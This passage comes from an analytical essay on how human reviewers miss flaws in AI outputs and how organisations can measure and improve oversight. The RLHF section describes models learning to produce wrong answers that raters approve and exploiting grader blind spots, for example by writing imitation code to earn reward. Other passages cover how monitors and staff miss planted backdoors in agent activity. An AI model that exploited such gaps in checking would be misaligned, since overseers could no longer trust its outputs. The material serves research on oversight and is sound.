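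Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent flaws, or 39%. Success depended heavily on the task. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 participants fixed it. In a timetable task, the code merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 fixed it. These results show the sorting effect. Each flaw made up 17% of the silent flaws, but the timetable flaw made up 26% of the unresolved ones and the billing flaw only 7%. If participants had spent all their time searching, the results would imply a mean search time of about four minutes for the billing flaw and 100 for the timetable flaw. They also spent time on other things, so both figures are too high, but they differ by a factor of about 25, compared with ten in the mixture above.

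Most participants did not realize they had missed something. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks with an unresolved silent flaw. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a flaw as when they resolved it. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more informative. The sixteen people who resolved one silent flaw and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task they got right.

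Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent flaw and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Someone who finds a flaw also has to diagnose it, fix it and test the result, so this difference doesn't show that longer checking led to detection. If that extra work took five minutes, participants would have spent equally long checking in both cases. Time on task is also little help in predicting which flaws people find. The timetable task took 8.7 minutes on average and the billing task 6.1.

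Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks, using their messages to the agent, their test runs and their edits.

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Did only generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the flaw but did not recognise it | 5 |
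| Recognised the flaw but did not fix it successfully | 4 |
| Fixed the flaw | 28 |

In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the flaw. A participant had to try something like a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero. In the 23 tasks with only generic checking, participants went beyond the required checks and might well say they had tested the code, but another ten minutes of the same checking would have found little. In nine other tasks, the participant already had evidence of the flaw, so stopping the search too early was not the problem. A minimum checking time might help those who relied on the required checks, but only if they used the time to test something new.

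The researchers showed participants their results after three tasks. Participants resolved ten of 36 silent flaws in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did some extra checking in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but they recognised the flaw in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first. By then they had had both practice and feedback, so either could explain the improvement. Advanced programmers also resolved more of the silent flaws (57%) than intermediate programmers (39%) or beginners (17%), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

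After a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent flaws that came in the very next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful and that one success was enough to undo this. However, the 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants also resolved roughly 40% of the silent flaws that came before the visible failure in the same round, so 12 of 24 is only slightly better than usual, whereas one of 11 is much worse.

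Sensible updating can't explain such a steep drop. A reviewer who has seen one flawed output out of two and uses Laplace's rule of succession would put the next output's chance of a flaw at 50%. One more correct output lowers that to 40%. With a mean search time of five minutes, this shortens the best check in the checking formula by only 1.1 minutes. If the drop is real, people must be reacting to the latest output far more strongly than it warrants.

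These were short exercises with planted flaws, and nothing depended on the code. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. The 39% applies to these six flaws, not to silent flaws in general, but the study is good evidence that an active, confident reviewer can see a check pass and still miss most of the flaws.

### What missed flaws teach a model

Training on human ratings rewards whatever raters approve, including outputs whose flaws they miss. In the mixture above, raters who check for ten minutes approve every sound output, 61% of outputs with a hard flaw, and 0.7% of those with an easy one. They therefore approve outputs with a hard flaw 90 times as often as outputs with an easy one.

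The effect on the model depends on how often it can produce sound outputs. In a simple form of training, the developer collects many outputs, keeps those that raters approved and trains the model to imitate them. The share of each kind of output then rises or falls in proportion to how often raters approve it. The table, calculated from the mixture, shows the effect of one round of this training on tasks the model usually does well and on tasks it can rarely do well.

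| | Sound | Easy flaw | Hard flaw | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks, before | 80% | 10% | 10% | 86% |
| Routine tasks, after | 93% | 0.1% | 7% | 97% |
| Difficult tasks, before | 1% | 89% | 10% | 8% |
| Difficult tasks, after | 13% | 8% | 79% | 61% |

On routine tasks, training reduces both easily detected flaws and hard ones, because reviewers approve sound outputs more often than flawed ones. But nearly all the remaining flaws are hard to detect, so the same reviewer, later checking the trained model's work for ten minutes, misses 60% of its flaws instead of 31%.

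On difficult tasks, the model mostly learns to be wrong in ways that raters don't notice. Approval rises by 53 percentage points but soundness by only 12, so a developer who looks only at approval will think the model has improved much more than it has. With more rounds of training, sound outputs would gradually replace the flawed ones, because raters in this example never reject sound outputs. Real raters do reject some, and developers usually limit how far training can move a model from where it started, so this may never happen in practice.

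Random misses do less of this damage. If the same 31% miss rate applied equally to every flaw, raters would approve outputs with a hard flaw 31% of the time instead of 61%, and sound outputs would become more common relative to them about twice as fast in each round. A rater who never opens the source therefore teaches the model that sources don't matter, which is worse than the weaker training signal from a rater whose attention wanders.

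### Evidence that models learn what checkers miss

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well on a reward that stands in for people's ratings. In one experiment, the model wrote short programs and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether each was correct. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available.

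After the model's training, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but correctness barely improved. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). If the exponential detection curve applies, the mean time needed to find a flaw rose from about seven minutes to nearly 13. The trained model wrote denser code that was harder to follow, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators tried.

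In another experiment, 35 people had three minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% after the model was trained with one reward, and from 47% to 70% after it was trained with another.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the story experiment's code and found serious problems. The automated grader that supplied the reward never received the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained received a shortened version, which lacked the information needed for the answer in about 87% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues gave both the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, although they found many of its prompts were cut short too.

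In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues replied that people with limited time can't check long articles either, so a grader without the story is a realistic stand-in for them. That fairly describes a reviewer who never opens the source, but not one who opens it and runs out of time. The story experiment shows what a model may learn when its grader can't check its answers, but gives little idea of how often ordinary ratings are that uninformed. The programming result has held up better, though nobody seems to have replicated it.

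Later studies mostly use automated graders, whose mistakes researchers can control. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. When the grader made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. Another grader accepted any answer close to the correct one, as a reviewer who doesn't check the last digits might. By about step 50 of training, it was approving nearly all wrong answers, so almost every answer earned the same reward and learning stalled. The outcome was worse when the grader approved any answer containing the word "python". Few answers contained the word at first, but the models learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

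Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such mistakes and reached the same conclusion more broadly. The damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. For purely random errors, the theory they discuss is simple. The training signal shrinks by a factor

J = 1 − share of flawed outputs approved − share of sound outputs rejected

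Raters who approve 31% of flawed outputs and reject 5% of sound ones leave 64% of the training signal (100 − 31 − 5), so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. No such formula exists for errors the model can learn to trigger, so a low miss rate measured before training is weak reassurance. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak AI judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of its newly awarded credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%.

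The evidence is limited because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used Alibaba's Qwen family, and most used mathematical tasks. Applying the conclusion to human raters is also an inference, but a reasonable one, because a model can learn to exploit any consistent gap in checking if it produces outputs that get through the gap often enough to be rewarded for them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to above 80%, while the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and technically true but misleading statements. *ContextRL* compared training sets in which 0% to 30% of the examples were wrongly approved answers, and the set with none produced the largest gains.

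*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this concern to AI agents that do safety research. It argues that if people train agents on flawed judgements of research, the agents will make the kinds of mistakes that those people are unlikely to catch in review. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but the prediction follows because the errors that survive training are the ones that similar reviewers missed before.

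### When volume outruns accuracy

A more accurate AI can cause more harm if people use it for more work. Naito writes the number of undetected errors as *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* is the error rate and *d* is the probability that a reviewer detects an error. If the number of outputs triples, the error rate halves and reviewers detect the same share of errors, undetected errors rise by half.

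They may not be able to. The next table uses the mix of easy and hard flaws and assumes an organisation produces 1,000 outputs a month before the change.

| | Outputs | Error rate | Time per check | Flaws found | Flaws approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 10% | 10 min | 69 | 31 |
| After, with three times the review hours | 3,000 | 5% | 10 min | 104 | 46 |
| After, with the same review hours | 3,000 | 5% | 3.3 min | 72 | 78 |

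With the same review hours, reviewers find about as many flaws as before, so their monthly figures look normal, but they miss two and a half times as many. If each missed flaw wastes 10 hours, the extra ones waste about 470 hours a month.

If all flaws take equally long to find, even a reviewer who follows the checking formula perfectly still has a 0.85% escape rate as the AI improves, so tripling the number of briefs triples the escapes.

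Whether the increase is bad depends on what the extra outputs are for. The escape rate in the table falls from 3.1% to 2.6% even when review hours stay the same, so anyone who relies on a single output is slightly safer. If the extra outputs replace human work that had as many flaws, the organisation has lost nothing. Naito argues that the total number matters in fields such as patent examination, court filings and peer review, where errors can cause severe or irreversible harm and anyone can submit more work.

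Patent offices offer some evidence that less time per item weakens review. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions came with fewer hours for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the work keeps growing. If it grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers halves the workload per reviewer, but that workload returns to its earlier level in 2.6 years.

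### How one approval shortens the next check

An approval usually leaves a record, such as a tick beside a code change, a signature or a journal's name on a paper. The record rarely shows how long the reviewer looked or what they tried. People who see it later treat it as evidence that the output is sound, so approving a flawed output can reduce the later checking that might have caught the flaw.

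Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on a brief with a 10% chance of a flaw, drawn from the same mixture, finds nothing and approves it. The chance that a flaw remains is 3.3%, but a colleague who assumes all flaws are easy to find would put it at 0.07%. If a flaw would take 2,000 minutes to undo, a 3.3% risk justifies another 24 minutes of checking, while the colleague's estimate justifies none. The colleague's error is larger still if the reviewer approved the brief without opening a single filing, because the chance of a flaw is then still 10% and the record of the approval looks the same.

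Even when a colleague also checks the brief, and each reviewer spends ten minutes on it, the pair misses 18% of the flaws. Either reviewer alone would miss 31%, so if their misses were independent, the pair would miss only about 9%. They miss more because almost all the flaws left after the first review are hard to find. If each relies on the other and checks for only five minutes, the pair misses 31%, the same as one person working for ten.

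AI reviewers have the same problem when they share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI therefore creates false confidence. Nine approvals look far more convincing than two, so a person who sees them has less reason to start checking.

Later readers often can't repeat the original check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research with AI or other automation. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A reader may take the released code as a sign of reliability without being able to confirm the result.

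The harm can spread quickly when other institutions act on an approval. Naito recalls that in 2020 the World Health Organization paused part of a major trial of hydroxychloroquine, a proposed treatment for COVID-19, because of a published paper based on data that nobody could verify. The paper was later retracted. Its peer reviewers had worked from the manuscript, and no amount of rereading it would have revealed a flaw in the underlying data.

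## Measuring whether reviewers still check

Approval records don't show how many flaws reviewers miss. To measure that, an organisation needs some outputs whose flaws it already knows or has found through a second, more thorough check. Many organisations instead rely on figures they already collect, such as approval rates and review times.

### Why the usual indicators mislead

A high approval rate may just mean that the outputs are good. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, suggests comparing how often people overrule a machine with the machine's measured error rate. It concludes that someone who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing. Reaching that conclusion about a reviewer requires a long record. At a 3% error rate, a perfect reviewer has a 5% chance of approving 100 outputs in a row, and a reviewer who catches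 a third of flaws has a 37% chance. The comparison also requires an independently measured error rate.

Elapsed time includes waiting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. A log of only the first and last times would show almost three hours of oversight, but not how much of that anyone spent reading. Pistillo and colleagues propose separately recording the delays before the flag, the review and the fix.

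Activity is hard to interpret too. In the study of programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who resolved a silent flaw spent 62% of the task not typing, when they may have been reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who didn't resolve one. Typing speed and cursor distance did not distinguish the two groups, and neither heart rate nor eye movements were a reliable sign. Experience with AI agents did not predict who found the flaws, and reported confidence was little help.

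### A measuring procedure

A more direct measurement has four steps:

1. Log each review. Record how long the output was open and in use, which sources the reviewer opened, which tests they ran and what they decided. Opening a source doesn't prove that someone read it, but a reviewer who never opened it can't have found a flaw that only the source reveals.
2. Seed known flaws. Put them in the normal queue at the normal workload, and make sure that somebody removes them before anyone relies on the output.
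3. Audit a random sample of approved outputs. Give the auditors ample time, and don't tell them who approved each output or what the reviewer wrote about it.
4. Use the results to estimate the detection curve and the escape rate.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar test that can also use past cases. The organisation takes enough time and resources to establish the right answer to an old case, then puts the case back into the queue to see whether reviewers catch the problem under their usual load.

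Where the organisation inserts the flaws determines what it measures. Suppose an automated monitor flags 80% of seeded flaws, a filter passes half of those to a person, and the person recognises 70% of the flaws they see. Showing flaws directly to the person would give a catch rate of 70%, while inserting them before the monitor would give 28%, the rate for the whole system. Filters can matter even more at AI companies. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50.

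Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity and counting how many get past both monitors and people. Companies have tested their AI monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the staff who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's comparison of approval requests used hired testers.

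### Estimating how many flaws escaped

Suppose reviewers check 600 financial briefs in a month, and the organisation adds another 40 with one seeded flaw each. The reviewers catch 14 of the 40, or 35%. With so few seeded flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 50%.

The reviewers also find 21 natural flaws, which are flaws the AI made itself. If they catch natural flaws at the same rate as seeded ones, the 600 briefs contain 21/0.35 = 60 natural flaws, of which 39 escape. The AI's error rate would then be 10% and the escape rate 6.5%. Across the interval for the catch rate, the number of escaped flaws ranges from 21 to 74. Allowing for chance in how many natural flaws the reviewers find widens this range to roughly 14 to 82.

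The blind audit provides a second estimate. The reviewers approved 579 of the ordinary briefs unchanged. If auditors check a random 100 of these and find seven flawed, the reviewers missed about 41, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 80. This estimate is no more precise than the first and takes 100 thorough checks, but it doesn't depend on seeded flaws resembling natural ones. Auditors also miss flaws, as Lijo points out. If they catch only 80%, the estimate rises to about 51. The organisation can measure the auditors' catch rate by seeding some flaws in the audit as well.

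The review times help estimate the detection curve. Suppose reviewers spend five minutes on each brief, so they search for 130 minutes in the 26 briefs whose seeded flaws they miss. They spend another 32 minutes finding the flaws in the other 14. If the exponential detection curve applies, the best estimate of the mean time to find a flaw is the total search time divided by the number of flaws found, or 162/14 = 11.6 minutes. Averaging only the successful searches would leave out the flaws that take longer to find and give just 2.3 minutes. With the costs used earlier, the best check would last about 19 minutes, so these reviewers stop much too soon.

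That estimate can mislead if reviewers search longer when they suspect something. Assigning checking times at random avoids this problem and shows whether the exponential curve is the right shape. Lijo did the equivalent with an AI reviewer by fixing how many figures it could look up. The exponential curve fitted the results only slightly better than a straight line.

The intervals above also treat the seeded flaws as independent. Suppose five reviewers each receive eight of the 40 flaws, and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1. The 40 flaws then provide only about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the interval for the catch rate widens to 19% to 55%. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, an interval that ignored differences between workers contained the true value 88% of the time instead of 95%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a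 study of AI code review with planted defects, reports that one of its own results no longer held after correction for a similar problem.

### When seeded flaws are easier to find

The estimate of 39 escapes depends heavily on whether natural flaws are as hard to find as seeded ones. In the next table, reviewers still catch 14 of the 40 seeded flaws and find 21 natural ones, and only the time it takes to find natural flaws changes.

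| Mean time to find a natural flaw | Share of natural flaws caught | Natural flaws present | Natural flaws escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as a seeded one | 58% | 36 | 15 |
| The same | 35% | 60 | 39 |
| Twice as long | 19% | 108 | 87 |
| Four times as long | 10% | 206 | 185 |

The audit, unlike more seeding, can show which row is right. If auditors find 15 flawed briefs in the 100 instead of seven, about 87 flaws got past reviewers, which matches the third row.

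Seeded flaws copied from those that reviewers caught in the past may be realistic, but they tend to be the easy ones. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard flaws, reviewers who check for ten minutes miss 31% of all flaws but would miss only 18% of seeded copies of the ones they had caught. The organisation would then estimate about half the true number of escapes. Flaws found later through audits or complaints are a better source because reviewers have already missed them once.

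Inserting an error can also leave clues. In Lijo's experiment, one kind of seeded error replaced one company's figure with another's, so the same number appeared twice in the brief. With one to nine lookups, the AI reviewer caught 89% of these but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Lijo planned to compare seeded errors with natural ones, but the model that wrote the drafts made no natural errors.

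Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) made that comparison for code in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, again with AI reviewers. Five language models reviewed 100 short code changes with injected bugs, as well as 50 real bug fixes from open-source projects. The researchers scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a reviewer misses bugs or raises false alarms. The best model scored 0.847 on the injected bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

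Seeding probably explains less of that gap than it first appears to. The typical change with an injected bug was five lines long and none was longer than 40, while 48 of the 50 real changes had at least 50 lines. Kumar and colleagues also located the real bugs automatically, from the lines that each fix had changed. On a separate set of 50 real changes, where people had listed the problems, the same model scored 0.364 and found 41% of the listed problems. The study supports the suspicion that seeded flaws overstate detection, but it can't show how much they would overstate it in changes of equal length or with human reviewers.

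### What airports learned from artificial threats

Many airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out afterwards whether they caught it. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Some showed a weapon passing through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. Unrealistic images were much more common when the software added the weapon to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

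Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the projected threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch. In the images of bags, the threats that screeners missed most often also tended to look the most realistic. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the others. The same problem could make the estimate for the financial briefs much too high. If a third of the 40 seeded flaws were so clumsy that every reviewer noticed them, those would account for 13 of the 14 catches.

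The scores are more reliable for comparing people than for estimating the absolute rate at which they catch problems. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners who catch more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. An organisation could use the same set of seeded flaws to see whether one team catches more than another, or more than it did last year. The comparison fails if one team has learned to recognise the seeded flaws.

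Seeding also changes how often reviewers expect to find a flaw. Airports raise that expectation deliberately, because people miss a larger share of rare targets, but it distorts a measurement of ordinary reviewing. Suppose the AI gets 1% of briefs wrong, so 600 briefs contain six flaws. Adding 40 briefs with seeded flaws raises the share of flawed briefs to 7.2%. With a mean search time of five minutes, a reviewer who follows the checking formula at the 1% rate spends 50 seconds on each brief and catches 15% of flaws. A reviewer who adjusts to the 7.2% rate spends 10.7 minutes and catches 88%. The measured catch rate of 88% would be correct, but only while the seeding continued.

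Real reviewers may adjust less, or more slowly. But telling people how they did can make them more careful, as may have happened in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. After seeing their first results, one programmer suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Seeding rarely and withholding results during a measurement would affect reviewers' behaviour less, but the measurement would take longer. If the organisation seeds one brief in 100, it needs 4,000 briefs to collect 40 results.

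GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests airport screeners. Some airports had failed to send their projection results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software, which limited the TSA's ability to use the results for training. The report also described a separate programme in which people posed as passengers to test screeners. The TSA itself judged the pass rates from that programme unreliable. In 2019, GAO warned that a test coordinator standing at the checkpoint might have alerted screeners to a test. An unusual sender or file name could give away a seeded brief in the same way.

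Pistillo and colleagues cite airport screening and US clinical laboratories as precedents for testing people who review AI agents. The laboratories must analyse samples whose results the testers know but the laboratories don't. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

### How many clean outputs justify stopping review

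An organisation whose AI seems very accurate may want to stop reviewing altogether. It needs evidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate. A run of outputs without flaws can supply that evidence. If the AI gets a share *q* of outputs wrong, the probability that *k* randomly chosen outputs are all clean is (1 − q)^k. Once that probability falls to 5%, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than *q*. The required number is

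k = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

Lijo applies this formula, which statisticians call the rule of three, to the decision to stop checking. If the acceptable error rate is 5%, a reviewer would need to check 59 outputs in a row without finding an error before stopping. If it is 0.1%, the reviewer would need to check 2,995. For the financial briefs, which have a break-even rate of 0.85%, the number is 352, or about 117 hours of work at 20 minutes per thorough check.

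A good AI can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is half the acceptable rate, it has only a 22% chance of producing 352 clean briefs in a row. At a tenth of the acceptable rate, the chance is still only 74%. An organisation can decide in advance to allow one flaw, but it then needs about 560 briefs. If it extends the sample only after finding a flaw, the true confidence will be lower than the stated 95%.

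Reviewers also have to check the outputs fully. If they catch 35% of flaws, they would have to find no flaws in about 1,000 briefs to provide the same evidence as 352 perfect checks. If their method can't reveal a certain kind of omission, reviewing more briefs won't provide any evidence about how often it occurs.

In Lijo's experiment, the drafting model produced 140 briefs without a natural error, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the costs in that experiment, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, and about 67 briefs without an error would be enough to show that the rate was lower than that. So the review could have stopped, although Lijo notes that the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of filings and were not fully independent.

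The count of clean briefs has to restart when the organisation changes the model, because the old model's outputs are not a sample of the new model's. A model that is better on average may still be worse at this task. If 176 of the 352 clean briefs came from before an update, the other 176 show only that the current model's error rate is below 1.7%. A new task, new instructions or a different source of documents can also change the error rate. The 352 briefs also need to represent the work that will go unchecked. Clean briefs about large companies with tidy accounts are weak evidence about the error rate for small companies with unusual accounts.

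An organisation may not notice such a change after it stops reviewing, so it still needs occasional audits. Suppose it audits one brief in 20 and the error rate jumps to 5%. On average, the auditors will see their first flawed brief after 400 have gone out, about 20 of them flawed.

### Fitting stopping models to review logs

Seeded flaws show how many flaws reviewers miss. Fitting a stopping model to the logs might also show why reviewers miss them, but different causes can produce the same log. In the checking formula, the length of a check depends on the believed error rate multiplied by the amount saved by finding a flaw, so a reviewer checks for exactly as long if the believed error rate halves and the amount saved doubles.

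Suppose three reviewers each spend 8.9 minutes on each brief. The true error rate is 10%, finding a flaw takes five minutes on average, and each flaw found saves 590 minutes. The first reviewer believes the error rate is 5%. The second knows the true rate but counts only half of the saving, because colleagues bear the rest of the damage. The third knows the true rate and counts the full saving, but has a time limit of 8.9 minutes per brief. The table shows how long each would check after one change.

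| Change | Over-trusts the AI | Has less at stake | Has a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 min | 8.9 min | 8.9 min |
| Organisation states the true error rate | 12.3 min | 8.9 min | 8.9 min |
| Organisation doubles the reviewer's stakes | 12.3 min | 12.3 min | 8.9 min |
| Organisation removes the time limit | 8.9 min | 8.9 min | 12.3 min |

Each reviewer shows a different pattern of responses across the three changes, provided they believe the stated error rate. Doubling the stakes doesn't separate the first two reviewers, but the formula predicts an increase of κ·ln 2, so the extra 3.5 minutes can be used to work out how quickly they think they find flaws. A reviewer who finds checking twice as tedious would respond just like the second reviewer. To tell those two apart, the organisation would have to change how much the reviewer's time is needed elsewhere, for example by shortening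 the queue.

The drift-diffusion model needs a different calculation, which Fudenberg and colleagues provide. For approval requests with seeded flaws, let *p* be the share of flawed requests that reviewers refuse among decisions that take a given time. Then

drift = √(average of (2p − 1)·ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2 × mean decision time))

bound = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2 × drift)

The average covers all decisions, and calculating the bound separately for each decision time shows whether reviewers become more or less cautious the longer they spend on a decision. If reviewers refuse 88.1% of flawed requests regardless of how long they take, and their average decision time is 76 time units, the formulas give a drift of 0.1 and a bound of 10, the same values used earlier for the unbiased reviewer.

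The units are arbitrary, because doubling the drift, the bounds and the noise would produce the same choices and times. The average catch rate and average time aren't enough to test the model, since some constant bound always fits both. Fudenberg and colleagues test the model by comparing the whole distribution of decision times with the one it predicts, which takes far more than 40 seeded flaws.

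Their formulas assume that people start midway between the two bounds, which is a poor assumption for reviewers who trust the AI. If reviewers refuse only 35% of flawed requests, the calculation implies that the evidence drifts towards approval, although the reviewers may have started close to approving. Requests also differ in difficulty. If reviewers quickly refuse obviously dangerous requests and slowly approve subtle ones, the bounds appear to fall over time even if everyone stays equally cautious. Setting the decision time in advance would help separate skill from caution, because a reviewer who has to answer after ten seconds can't choose to stop after three.

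## Choosing changes that make review catch more

An organisation that knows why its reviewers stop early can choose a remedy that addresses the cause. Besides telling reviewers the AI's true error rate, it can make flaws quicker to find, have reviewers spend their time on different outputs, ask them to form a judgement before they see the AI's, or change the consequences they face for missing a flaw.

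### Making flaws quicker to find

Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports the operations researcher Gérard Cachon's comment that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. The checking formula supports this, since linking every figure in a financial brief to its source can halve the mean search time, κ, and with it the escape rate. A longer check also reduces escapes, but it takes more of the reviewer's time.

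The gain disappears if a manager uses all of it to make review faster. If κ and the reviewer's checking time both fall from five minutes to 2.5, the reviewer still lets through 3.7% of briefs. Links can also point to the wrong line, and a reviewer who trusts such a link may never look at the right line.

Splitting outputs into smaller ones helps when reviewers spend about the same time on each output, whatever its length. If a reviewer spends about five minutes on anything that arrives, splitting a two-page brief into two one-page briefs doubles the time each page gets. A reviewer who has only five minutes for both pages catches the same share of flaws either way. Splitting also hides contradictions between the pages, because nobody reads them side by side.

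An AI critic is a model that reads an output and points to suspect passages. It helps reviewers find the flaws it flags more quickly, but doesn't make the others easier to find. Suppose a critic flags six of the ten flaws in 100 briefs and raises no false alarms. The other 94 briefs still contain four flaws, an error rate of 4.3%. A reviewer who knows this should search each of them for 8.1 minutes, about four minutes less than without the critic, and 0.8% of all briefs will go out flawed. If the reviewer instead assumes that unflagged briefs are sound, 4% will go out flawed, slightly more than if the reviewer had checked each brief for five minutes without a critic.

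The flaws the critic misses may also be hard for people to find. If a reviewer needs an average of 20 minutes to find each one, the best check lasts only 4.5 minutes and 3.2% of briefs go out flawed. A critic tested only on how many flaws it finds could therefore score very well and still leave the reviewer with flaws they struggle to find.

Evidence that critics help people in practice is mixed at best. The GPT-4 checklist that Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers did not improve their accuracy. In a study Wharton discusses, Alex Moehring and collaborators gave hundreds of professional radiologists a diagnostic AI. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet the radiologists who had it did no better on average than those who didn't.

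Part of the trouble was that the radiologists double-counted evidence. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, but they also treated it as separate evidence when both were often based on the same features of the image. The same mistake could shorten a review. Suppose a brief has a 10% chance of a flaw, and its tidy reconciliation table triples the odds that it is sound. The chance of a flaw falls to 3.6%, which justifies 7.2 minutes of checking. If the critic approves the brief because of the same table and the reviewer counts that approval as new evidence, the reviewer will put the chance at 1.2% and check for only 1.8 minutes. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI can help more than a stronger one if it draws on information the person hasn't seen. A critic would meet that condition if it read the company's filings instead of just rereading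 the brief.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

Reviewers can also spend less time on outputs that are probably right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested how to divide work between people and an AI that states how sure it is, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). They asked 1,501 US adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each participant saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true, could search the web, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

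Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. This is roughly optimal under the search model. Spending less effort also did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how good participants' own judgements were before participants combined them with the AI's. The clearest decline was on statements the AI rated probably false, where the share of correct judgements fell by 2.7 percentage points.

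Overconfidence did more damage. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. People overruled the AI too often when it was fairly sure, and would have done better to copy its answer. They did better than the AI when it was unsure. For example, they were right 62% of the time when its estimate was 50%.

This suggested letting the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and sending the other cases to people. Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy against alternatives in a second experiment with 80,000 judgements. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

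| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 sec |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 sec |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 sec |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 sec |

Having people look at every statement took more than twice as long as the best policy and gave worse answers. The AI's estimate added almost nothing in the cases that went to people, because it was close to 50% for those.

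People have less to add when the AI is better. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. Using people's behaviour measured in 2024, Agarwal and colleagues predict that the best policy would send 13.9% of the statements to people and raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people decided every case with the AI's estimate in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The benchmark may partly explain why the predicted gain is so small, since the researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent mistakes and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

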